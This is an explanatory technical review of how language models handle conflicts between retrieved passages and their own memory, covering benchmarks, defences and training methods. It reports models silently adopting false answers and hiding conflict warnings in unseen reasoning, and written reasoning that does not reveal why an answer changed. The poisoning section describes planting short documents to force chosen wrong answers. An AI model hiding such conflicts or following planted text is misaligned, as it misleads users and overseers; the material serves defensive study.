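When a passage doesn't answer the question, a model meant to answer from passages should abstain. Zhou and colleagues tested this with their 113 multiple-choice news questions from RealTime QA. For 50 of them, the documents from the web search did not contain the answer. The researchers added "I don't know" to the choices and made it the correct one for those 50. One of the 50 questions asked from which African country the runner Mo Farah was trafficked to Britain, and came with a short biography of an energy campaigner. With the base wording, text-davinci-003 chose Somalia. When the question asked for Bob's opinion, it chose "I don't know".

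The table shows accuracy for each wording. It leaves out text-davinci-003's accuracy on the answerable questions, which was 100% throughout.

| Wording | text-davinci-003, unanswerable | Llama-2-7B-chat, unanswerable | Llama-2-7B-chat, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.6% | 14.3% | 88.7% |
| Attributed ("based on the given text") | 65.3% | 16.3% | 87.1% |
| Instructed | 81.6% | 26.5% | 91.9% |
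| Opinion-based | 83.3% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Opinion-based with instruction | 87.8% | 36.7% | 88.7% |
| The same, with three demonstrations | 89.8% | 91.8% | 43.5% |

Better prompt wording alone raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 30.6% to 87.8%, without lowering its accuracy on the answerable ones. The smaller Llama model improved much less until the prompt included demonstrations, and then it got more than half of the answerable questions wrong. A test of abstention therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. This test was small, so each unanswerable question changed the accuracy by 2 percentage points, and it listed abstaining as a choice, which made abstaining easy.

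Abstaining is harder when the passage is about the right subject but lacks one detail. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of such questions. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continued training that uses the set, describes a passage with 2009 figures for solo drivers but only 2015 figures for carpoolers. The question is which group was larger in 2009, and the correct response is "unknown".

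However, users don't always want the model to abstain. In Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 was supposed to keep its original answer when an update was irrelevant. A prompt should therefore include instructions for when the passages don't help. If the answer has to come from the documents, the model should abstain. Otherwise, it can answer from memory and mention that the passages didn't cover the question.

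Unhelpful text in the prompt can keep a model from giving an answer it remembers correctly. In the PopQA experiments, a passage without the answer roughly halved text-davinci-003's accuracy. Extra text can also lower accuracy when the prompt includes a correct passage. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents, chosen for their similarity to the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2% and Claude Opus's from 93.9% to 84.3%. On questions where the passage was right and Claude's memory was wrong, the share of replies that matched neither rose from 5.7% to 15.5%, so Claude was not simply going back to its memory. GPT-4o and Claude Opus date from 2024, and newer models may cope better, but a program should still leave weak search results out of the prompt.

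### Passages that are false

*RECALL*, an early benchmark for false evidence by Liu, Huang and colleagues, used descriptions of historical events and scientific terms. ChatGPT altered either the answer in a passage or some other part of it, and four open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters chose between the true answer and the false one. Of the questions they had answered correctly without a passage, the models got 56% to 85% wrong when the answer was altered and 4% to 18% wrong when only the surrounding text was altered. Most of the errors in the latter case were ordinary reading mistakes, since false surrounding text lowered accuracy by less than 5 points compared with the original passage.

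The higher figures exaggerate how much knowledge the models gave up, because a guess between two choices is right half the time. Llama 2 answered 62.2% of the event questions correctly without a passage. The usual correction for chance, (0.622 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), implies that it answered about 24% of the questions from knowledge, so roughly three in five of its correct answers were probably guesses.

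*ClashEval* tests whether models accept true passages as well as whether they reject false ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every passage. GPT-4o wrote about 1,300 questions from web pages on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. The researchers then changed the answers in the passages by different amounts, multiplying numbers by between 0.1 and 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o remembered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the passage gave 3 mg or 300 mg.

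The table covers only cases in which exactly one of the two sources was right:

| Model | Memory right: follows the false passage | Memory right: keeps its answer | Passage right: follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
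| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o followed false passages almost twice as often. A model can therefore get better at rejecting false passages without rejecting more true corrections. This is easier in the test than in practice, because many of the test's errors are absurd. Models followed a false passage less often the further its answer was from the truth. A dose of 45 mg, for example, is much harder to reject than one of 300 mg. The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, half the figure in the table, apparently because it divides the same errors by the number of questions in both groups combined.

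Models were also less likely to follow a passage when they had given their remembered answer a high probability. Wu and colleagues used this to choose between the two answers. They ranked the probability of each answer among others of its kind, with or without a passage, and kept the answer with the higher rank. For GPT-4o, this reduced the share of false passages it followed from about 61% to 21%, but it also made the model keep a wrong memory more often, in 17% of the cases where the passage was right instead of 4%. From these figures one can estimate when the method is worth using:

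```
errors avoided when the passage is false   60.8 − 21.4 = 39.4 points
errors added when the passage is true      17.0 −  4.2 = 12.8 points
break-even share of false passages         12.8 / (39.4 + 12.8) ≈ 25%
```

If fewer than about a quarter of the conflicts come from false passages, the method does more harm than good. It would be a bad choice for a store of verified updates, where nearly every conflict means the memory is out of date.

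*FaithEval* scores answers based on false passages the opposite way. In its counterfactual task, a model is correct when it follows the passage, even against common sense, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes the benchmark. The other two tasks use the questions with missing details and a set of contradictory documents. The three tasks have 4,992 items in total. The best models from different developers had combined scores from 30.3% to 76.8%, and larger models did not necessarily score higher.

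The same reply can thus be right in *FaithEval* and wrong in *ClashEval*. *FaithEval* measures whether a model can work within a text that it has reason to doubt, which matters for analysing documents or fiction, while *ClashEval* measures whether the model's answers are true. Developers should choose the benchmark that matches the model's intended use. A lower score on *FaithEval*'s counterfactual task may only mean that a model has become harder to mislead.

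### Poisoned collections

In a poisoning attack, someone plants false text in a collection so that a system will give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, studied an attacker with little control, who knows the question and its correct answer and can insert one document of at most 100 words. The attacker can't see or change the model, the retriever, the system's instructions or the rest of the collection. Anyone who can edit a wiki, publish a web page that a search engine indexes or add to a company's knowledge base could be in this position.

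The researchers compared five kinds of planted document on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Contriever retrieved five passages for each question, and an attack counted as successful if the reply contained the wrong answer. Depending on the dataset, the most effective attack succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on GPT-5.2, 69% to 91% on GPT-5.5 and 48% to 60% on DeepSeek-V4-flash. The range for GPT-4o, an older model, was 41% to 67%, so newer models were not reliably safer. On GPT-5.5, the most effective documents presented the wrong answer as a recent update, as genuine corrections also do.

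These rates may be somewhat too high, because a reply that mentions the wrong answer to reject it still counts as a successful attack. The measure therefore penalises models that tell the user about a conflict.

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five published defences. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack against each one on Natural Questions:

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
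|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 60% |
| Reword the question before searching | 98% | 89% | 54% |
| Filter out passages that look inconsistent | 76% | 72% | 44% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| Compare the passages with the model's own knowledge | 9% | 68% | 62% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 21% | 16% | 10% |

Comparing passages with memory was the best defence for GPT-5.2 but did not help DeepSeek-V4-flash. Voting was the most consistent defence, though on HotpotQA at least one attack still succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-5.2.

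A defence with a low attack success rate may still be unsuitable for a system that has to accept updates, since rejecting every new fact would also stop these attacks. If a governor took office yesterday and only one of five passages reports it, a vote among the passages will favour the predecessor, and so will a comparison with the model's memory. Each defence therefore also needs a test with true updates, to measure how many it blocks. Published tests often leave out this kind of error. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that 12 of 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the setting they used. It also found that filters' scores depended heavily on how the researchers had built the planted passages.

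Controlling the collection avoids some of this trade-off. An operator can restrict who may add documents, record the source and date of each passage, and hold back a changed answer until a trusted source or a second independent one confirms it. Several copies of the same article shouldn't count as independent sources. Waiting for confirmation delays some true updates, but it doesn't reject them merely because they contradict older text.

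### Passages that disagree with each other

Passages can also disagree because some are older or because the question has more than one reasonable meaning. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied such cases with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5 reader that reads up to 100 retrieved passages together. They first replaced the answer in every passage that contained it. The reader then almost never gave the original answer, with a memorisation ratio of 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. It had learned to rely on its retrieved passages because they had contained the right answer nearly 90% of the time.

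The result changed when Chen and colleagues altered only a random half of the passages containing the answer. On Natural Questions, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reader uses its memory to break ties. That may be only part of the explanation, because the altered passages were also less coherent than the originals. When the researchers used more realistic substitutes, such as answers from an outdated copy of Wikipedia, the reader favoured the original answer less.

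The reader's answers also depended mostly on a few passages. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item contained the answer. When the researchers replaced the original answer with a substitute in all but the passage that received the most attention from the reader, the reader still gave the original answer 41% of the time and the substitute 33% of the time. The number of passages supporting each answer would therefore not predict what such a reader does.

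The reader's confidence was little help in detecting the conflict. After the swap in half of the Natural Questions passages, the probability of the correct answer fell in only about half of the cases. The reader also often missed changes in the wording around an answer. For example, if a passage said that the 1995 Buffalo Bills won their division and was edited to say that they did not, the reader should no longer have answered "1995". Even when every sentence containing the answer was negated this way, the reader gave the original answer 71% of the time.

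Chen and colleagues then trained a separate program to recognise conflicts and abstain. Training on artificial conflicts evidently prepares such a program poorly for real changes. After training on swapped names, it made the right decision 98.6% of the time on other swapped names, but only 28.6% of the time on conflicts between Wikipedia copies from 2018 and 2021. Training on conflicts between dates raised the 28.6% to 92.9%, though that test had only 55 pairs of examples.

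Later evidence from chat models suggests that extra documents can also protect against a false one. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o followed a false document 58.2% of the time when given only that document, and 38.3% when given four similar documents as well. It kept its correct remembered answer 53.5% of the time with the extra documents, up from 35.5%. The extra documents may have supported the true answer or drawn attention away from the false document. They also slightly reduced how often GPT-4o followed a true document that corrected its remembered answer, from 90.3% to 86.8%.

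When facts change over time, dates can resolve many apparent contradictions between passages. A page from 2022 that names Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania and one from 2023 that names Josh Shapiro can both be right. A program should therefore put the date of each passage in the prompt and tell the model which date the question is about. If the dates don't settle the matter, the model should give both answers and their sources. *FaithEval* tests part of this behavior with a set of contradictory documents. The model must report the conflict, and choosing either answer counts as wrong.

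### Telling the user about a conflict

Whichever answer the model chooses, the user can check it only if they know there was a disagreement. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, measured how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B disclose one. Their own questions covered psychology, economics and health, and came from MMLU-Pro, an advanced multiple-choice test. They kept a question only if every model answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. A language model then wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

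In the first experiment, the models read the document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. The researchers added items from Xie and colleagues' conflict test and from *FaithEval*. In every group except the *FaithEval* items, the models adopted the false answer most of the time, and they mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their justifications. They accepted the psychology documents most often and flagged them least. The models probably resisted the *FaithEval* passages because these contain openly counterfactual claims.

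Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways that models adopt a false answer. In silent adoption, the more common one, the model gives the false answer without mentioning any conflict. In flagged adoption, which happened most with the Gemini and Qwen models, it gives the false answer but points out the conflict, which at least warns the user. Models that flagged a conflict also kept the correct answer much more often, but this doesn't prove that flagging caused them to, because a document that is easy to recognise as false is easier both to flag and to reject.

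Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen marked the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification for the user, while Claude marked it more often in the justification. Many chat services hide the reasoning, so users of the first three models would often miss a warning that the model had already written.

The second experiment put the documents into ordinary requests. In one example, a document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest. The user asked the model to use it either to expand personal study notes or to update a hospital's emergency protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests like the protocol update more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than the others. Of the five models, only these two were less willing to do the task when the stakes were higher.

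Whether the models disclosed a conflict depended more on how plausible the document was than on the stakes. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user is also least likely to catch. The five models, not experts, rated the documents' plausibility, so the ratings partly measure what the models find suspicious. The models also sometimes flagged a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer, so a warning is a reason to check but doesn't prove there is an error.

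The researchers used no system prompt, and it is unclear how much an instruction to disclose conflicts would help. An instruction for a store of checked, dated updates might read:

```
Answer from the passages. Each one has a source and a date.
If they do not answer the question, reply "Not in the passages".
If they disagree, use the one that applies on the date in the
question. If the dates do not settle it, give both answers.
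After the answer, add a line that begins "Conflict:". Name any
passage that disagrees, and state whether your own knowledge does.
Write "Conflict: none" if there is no disagreement.
```

Because the last line is required, a program can count the warnings and compare them with the conflicts the developer planted in a test. For unvetted web pages, the second rule could instead let the model answer from memory, provided it labels the answer as coming from memory.

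### Whether written reasoning explains a changed answer

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals why it followed or rejected a passage. The test used 200 questions and eight models, counting versions with and without built-in reasoning separately. In one prompt, the model had already answered when the user presented a contradicting source. Another told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under the two prompts.

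The reasoning hardly changed when the answer did. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between the two pieces of reasoning averaged 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled under both prompts that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had co-discovered a comet and taught the guitar. Under one prompt it then accepted the document's claim that he was a politician, and under the other it rejected the claim.

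The comparison probably understates the differences. Before measuring similarity, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may be what explains the choice. The similarity score also changes only a little when two texts list the same facts but reach opposite conclusions. The results do show that listing correct facts is not evidence that the model used them to decide.

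Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer, on 12 pairs. It cited specific facts under one prompt and said it lacked specific knowledge under the other. The models' confidence ratings, from 1 to 5, were slightly more informative. For obscure subjects, they were higher when the model had known the answer beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134. The instruction in the prompt predicted the answer far better than the reasoning or the ratings did. When told to use only the document, the models followed it 97.8% of the time on average and never gave the remembered answer.

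For opposite answers, the hidden reasoning differed more than the explanations written for the user, with an average similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.787. Nearly all of that gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and there was no gap for Claude. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that mentions of a conflict often appeared in a newer Gemini model's reasoning but not in its reply. A program that can access the reasoning should search both the reasoning and the reply for mentions of a conflict and show any warning to the user.

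## Training and decoding methods that make a model follow its evidence

Instructions and demonstrations do not always make a model follow its passages. GPT-5.2 still did much worse on implausible passages when told to use only the text, and demonstrations of abstaining cost Llama-2-7B-chat accuracy on answerable questions. Demonstrations with passages also take up space in every request. Developers with more access to a model have other options:

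| Method | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights | The weights, or a company's fine-tuning service |
| Context-aware decoding | The choice of each word | The model's scores for possible next words, with and without the passage |
| Intervention inside the network | Internal activations | A copy of the model whose activations the developer can read and alter |

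Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold what the last two methods need. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested GPT-5.2 with and without passages but could not apply any decoding method to it because OpenAI's service did not provide the scores. OpenAI is also ending its fine-tuning service. The methods below are therefore mostly for models with downloadable weights.

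### Adding swapped passages to the training data

Longpre and colleagues trained their T5 reader on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. Whenever the passage contained the answer, they added a copy of the training example, replaced the answer in its passage with another entity, and made that entity the correct answer. This enlarged the training set by about a quarter. The same question could now have different correct answers depending on the passage, so memorising one answer no longer worked.

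| Test questions | Memorisation ratio, before and after | Exact match on unedited passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The ratios are near zero partly because the reader was tested on the same kind of edit it had trained on. The gains in exact match are better evidence because they were measured on unedited passages. These gains were largest on questions with unfamiliar answers, where memory could help least.

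Exact match on the training questions fell by 6.0 points, although the paper's table lists the difference as −5.0. The score probably fell because the reader now answered from memory less often when it misread the passage. This drop matters little for a system that has to answer new questions.

The added copies also raised the share of training passages that contained the answer, so some of the improvement may come from better evidence during training rather than from the conflicts.

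### How poor retrieval during training weakens a reader

Longpre's reader models had higher memorisation ratios after training on lower-ranked passages, because a reader has to memorise any answer that its passage lacks. If the question in a training example is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the passage is about the architecture of Bath, the correct output is still "Jane Austen". After thousands of such examples, the reader relies less on all passages, including those that contain the answer.

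Removing passages that lack the answer's words does not fully solve the problem, since a passage can contain the words without supporting the answer. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, estimated by hand how many of their TriviaQA training passages failed to support the answer under different filters. They then tested the models on edited passages, using questions that the models had answered correctly closed-book before this training. The last two columns show how often each model gave the passage's answer:

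| Training data | Passages that fail to support the answer | PaLM, 62 billion parameters | T5, 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no filter | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| Passage must contain the answer's words | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter filter | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| TriviaQA left out | 0% | 52% | 69% |

None of these models trained on edited passages, so cleaner data alone more than tripled PaLM's update rate. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the last row also leaves out all the TriviaQA questions, and only ordinary training required the model to give the true answer even when a passage was irrelevant.

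### Using relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones

A reader that learns only from good passages has no practice with bad ones. In the same experiments, models trained only on relevant passages were the most likely to copy an answer from an irrelevant one. Li and colleagues' own method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), therefore uses four kinds of example, each with a label for the source of the answer:

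| Passage | Output the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Relevant | The true answer, "(from context)" |
| Edited to support another answer | The new answer, "(from context)" |
| Irrelevant | The model's own closed-book answer, "(irrelevant context)" |
| None | The model's own closed-book answer, "(empty context)" |

When the passage is irrelevant, the model learns to give the answer it remembers, even if that answer is wrong. Training it to give the true answer instead would recreate the problem with the passage about Bath, because the model would have to memorise something the passage does not contain.

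One test passage described David Gilmour and Roger Waters as members of the Rolling Stones. A T5 model trained with KAFT answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)", while three comparison models answered "Pink Floyd". Another question asked how British art had survived in Normandy, but the passage was about Norman art in Britain. The comparison models copied "stonework or metalwork" from the passage, while the KAFT model answered "In museums (irrelevant context)".

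The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, followed edited passages 24 times as often with KAFT as with ordinary training, so the ordinary version must have followed about 4% of them or fewer. KAFT also made the model six times as likely as the ordinary version to avoid copying from irrelevant passages, and 1.6 times as likely as the model before any fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues found little sign that training on false passages taught the models false facts. When asked closed-book, the largest model gave the false answer to 0.7% of questions, up from 0.6% before the training. The main drawback is the work involved. Each model needs its own training set because the targets include its remembered answers, and training the largest model took 12,190 hours of processor time on Google's AI chips.

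### Giving a remembered answer and a passage-based answer

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 to give two answers at once. When an edited passage credited John Locke with Michelangelo's *Pietà*, the model's output amounted to:

```
contextual: John Locke, parametric: Michelangelo
```

A "parametric" answer comes from the model's weights. A program can compare it with the answer based on the evidence and warn the user when the two differ, which would prevent the silent adoption of false answers that Luo and colleagues observed.

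The training data combined ordinary, edited, empty and random passages. The correct contextual answer for empty and random passages was "unanswerable". When trained on all four types, the 11-billion-parameter model gave the passage's answer for 84.91% of edited passages, compared with 66.81% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unedited passages fell slightly, from 79.34% to 78.10%. Neeman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have scored higher on edited passages partly because it learned to spot the odd name in an edited text.

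Separating the two answers worked only when training included all the types of passage. The two answers should differ on edited passages, and the model trained on all of them gave identical answers in 18.46% of cases. Leaving the empty and random passages out of training raised that figure to 92.45%, and leaving out the edited passages raised it to 99.71%.

The "remembered" answer still depended on the passage. It was correct for 31.14% of the questions when the passage was empty but 44.69% when the passage was edited, presumably because the rest of the text contained clues. The passage could also introduce errors into the remembered answer. After an edit changed Sigmund Freud's name, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as the founder of psychoanalysis in both answers. Asking the question again in a separate request without a passage takes more computation, but it prevents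 the passage from influencing the remembered answer and works with any model.

### Reinforcement learning on conflicting evidence

The methods so far show a model the correct output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them against a known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, gives each attempt an advantage that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

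```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group)
            / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of five attempts are right. The average score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

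The answer treated as correct in training determines which source a model learns to rely on. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods with opposite aims. Trustworthy-Alignment rewards a model for giving the answer in an edited passage, while Knowledgeable-R1 strengthens a model's use of its memory when the evidence is misleading. A third method, KCR, trains a model to choose between contradictory passages.

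ReCon, from November 2026, trains on conflicts between passages and conflicts between a passage and memory together. Mixing the two in ordinary GRPO lets whichever produces larger advantages dominate. ReCon corrects this at each training step:

1. It compares the average size of the advantages for the two conflict types. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it picks the type with the smaller average.
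2. It draws questions of that type on which every recent attempt failed.
3. For each question, it selects a failed attempt in which the model was uncertain and gave the correct answer a relatively high probability.
4. It goes back to a point in that attempt where the model's uncertainty rose sharply, and has the model write new endings from there.

The new endings are more likely to include a success than fresh attempts are, and one success is enough to produce a learning signal. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the target answer, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. CK-PLUG is a decoding method without training. The other methods use part of ConflictBANK for training, and RAMDocs tests whether the gains carry over to different documents.

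| Method | ConflictBANK, passages disagree | ConflictBANK, passage against memory | RAMDocs, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK-PLUG | 63.2 | 47.7 | 40.5 |
| GRPO | 78.4 | 74.2 | 53.3 |
| Trustworthy-Alignment | 77.8 | 73.3 | 47.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 54.3 |
| KCR | 82.2 | 74.6 | 52.3 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 | 58.7 |

Training on one conflict type and then the other made the model worse at the type it had learned first. When it trained on conflicts between passages first, its final score on them was 70.8, compared with 78.4 after ordinary mixed training. Extra attempts alone did not explain ReCon's gain. When Ma and colleagues used the same number of extra attempts on both types, regardless of which was weaker, the model scored 74.2 on conflicts with memory, the same as with GRPO.

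The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. ReCon needs training examples labeled by type of conflict. The scores measure agreement with a target answer, so they are not update rates and cannot show how closely a model follows its passages.

Reinforcement learning can also reward memorisation. *ConvMem* (2026) describes a case involving MemAgent, an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The document named a filmmaker as "Lev Yilmaz", but MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz". That form appears in the dataset's answer key, and *ConvMem* describes it as a typing error. One case can't show how common this is, but a reward for matching the key favours that answer whatever the document contains, just as ordinary training favours memorised answers when retrieval fails.

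### Training a small add-on

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a soft prompt, a short series of vectors used in place of words at the start of the prompt. They also fed in three scores: how closely the passage matches the question in meaning, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model seems able to answer from memory. The additions amount to 0.3% of the model's parameters.

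When irrelevant text made up 30% of the evidence, exact match for Llama-3-8B fell by 7.2 points with this method, 16.7 with KAFT and 18.4 with prompting alone. It is less clear that the factual score detects conflicts with memory, because the paper defines it as a comparison between the passage and the question, and the question usually states no answer for the passage to contradict.

### Context-aware decoding

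A model chooses each word from a list of scores, and decoding is the procedure for making that choice. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model twice for every word, once with the passage and once without. It then favours words that the passage made more likely:

```
new score of a word = (1 + α) × score with the passage
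                    − α × score without the passage
```

The scores here are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The setting α controls the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the formula is equivalent to:

```
new probability ∝ p(with) × [ p(with) / p(without) ]^α
```

Take a model that remembers Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania and reads a passage naming Josh Shapiro. With only these two words to choose from and α set to 1, the calculation might be:

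| Next word | Without the passage | With the passage | p(with)² / p(without) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 90% | 60% | 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4 | 20% |
| Shapiro | 10% | 40% | 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 | 80% |

Ordinary decoding would still choose Wolf, because the passage raised Shapiro's probability but not enough. CAD amplifies the passage's effect, and with α at 0.5 it would raise Shapiro's probability to about 62%.

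Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for knowledge conflicts and measured exact match on Natural Questions passages:

| Model | Edited passages, ordinary | Edited passages, CAD | Unedited passages, ordinary | Unedited passages, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 18.8 | 36.9 | 29.2 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA also improved by about 10 points on the unedited passages, so not all of its 28-point gain came from overriding remembered answers. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on instructions and on Natural Questions, gained little on edited passages and lost 3 points on unedited ones. Current models already follow short, simple claims more than 95% of the time, so CAD can improve little on such questions.

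### When the passage is wrong or unhelpful

CAD does not check whether a passage is true. If a false passage makes a wrong answer more likely, CAD may make it likely enough for the model to give it. CAD is therefore suited to collections that someone has checked, but risky for open web search.

CAD can even replace a correct answer that the passage supports. Tao and Agrawal asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, with a passage naming Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding gave Gambon with and without the passage, but CAD gave Richard Harris, the first actor. This can happen because CAD favors answers whose probability increases by a large factor when the passage is added. Suppose the passage, which mentions the first actor's death, lowers Gambon from 95% to 90% and raises Harris from 0.5% to 9%. With α at 1, Gambon scores 0.81 / 0.95, or 0.85, and Harris scores 0.0081 / 0.005,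 or 1.62.

Tao and Agrawal's alternative decides at each word how to use the two runs:

- If the runs nearly agree and the one without the passage is confident, it takes the word from that run.
- Otherwise, if the run with the passage is confident, it takes the word from that run.
- If neither condition holds, it uses a method like CAD.

This method kept the answer "Gambon" and the date 1 January 1979 for when the United States normalised relations with China. Ordinary decoding and CAD had both answered the China question incorrectly because of a passage mentioning an announcement in 1978. Tao and Agrawal found that the method rarely needed the CAD-like step, so most of the benefit came from choosing between the two ordinary runs.

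The "no worse" in the paper's title has a narrow meaning. The method is certain to preserve the remembered answer only if it takes every word from the run without the passage. If a false passage makes the model confident in a wrong answer, the model follows the passage.

### Attention heads that favour memory or the passage

Researchers have also tried to find the parts of a network that determine whether it answers from memory or from the prompt. Many have looked at attention heads, small components in each layer that carry information from earlier words to the current position. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b with prompts stating, for example, that the capital of Poland is London. For each head, the researchers calculated how much its output raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London".

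One attention head in particular promoted the remembered capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. The researchers changed nothing else, so this is strong evidence that the head affected the outcome. But the same change failed on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, where it reduced both remembered answers and answers from the prompt. The head mostly promoted geographical words, so it probably stored geographical knowledge rather than controlling the use of memory in general.

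Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, blocked connections inside GPT-2 XL to trace how it handles a conflict between a remembered answer and one in the prompt. Information about the question reached the final position first. In later layers, "memory heads" brought in the remembered answer and "context heads" copied the one in the prompt. On questions about capital cities that the models could answer from memory, disabling memory heads raised the use of the prompt's answer from 50.3% to 88.8% on average across eight models, and disabling context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%.

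### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role depends on the kind of conflict. In Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of a false capital when the prompt stated it in one sentence. Removing each head raised that probability by between 0.11 and 0.18. When a fluent passage supported the false capital, however, removing two of these heads separately lowered its probability by 0.17 and 0.13. A developer who had chosen to remove those two heads based on single-sentence tests would have made the model less likely to follow a real article.

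Removing too many heads at once could also reduce the benefit. When the prompt contained a fluent false passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Removing an early head changes what later heads receive, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researchers tested it alone.

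Their method, JuICE, is meant to avoid both problems. It uses only heads that help in every type of conflict, and it runs the model twice. The first run is unaltered and records those heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. The table compares exact match on edited Natural Questions passages. PH3 is Jin and colleagues' method.

| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
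| No intervention | 38.7 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 40.9 | 39.6 | 33.4 |
| CAD | 56.9 | 29.8 | 34.7 |
| PH3 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 25.3 |
| JuICE | 58.4 | 49.5 | 35.3 |

JuICE did best on all three, but on Llama 3 it was less than 2 points better than an instruction, which needs no access to the model's internals. Much of its advantage in the paper's averages comes from proverbs with an unusual ending, where its lead was much larger. The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions. For question answering, it therefore makes sense for a developer to try an instruction first.

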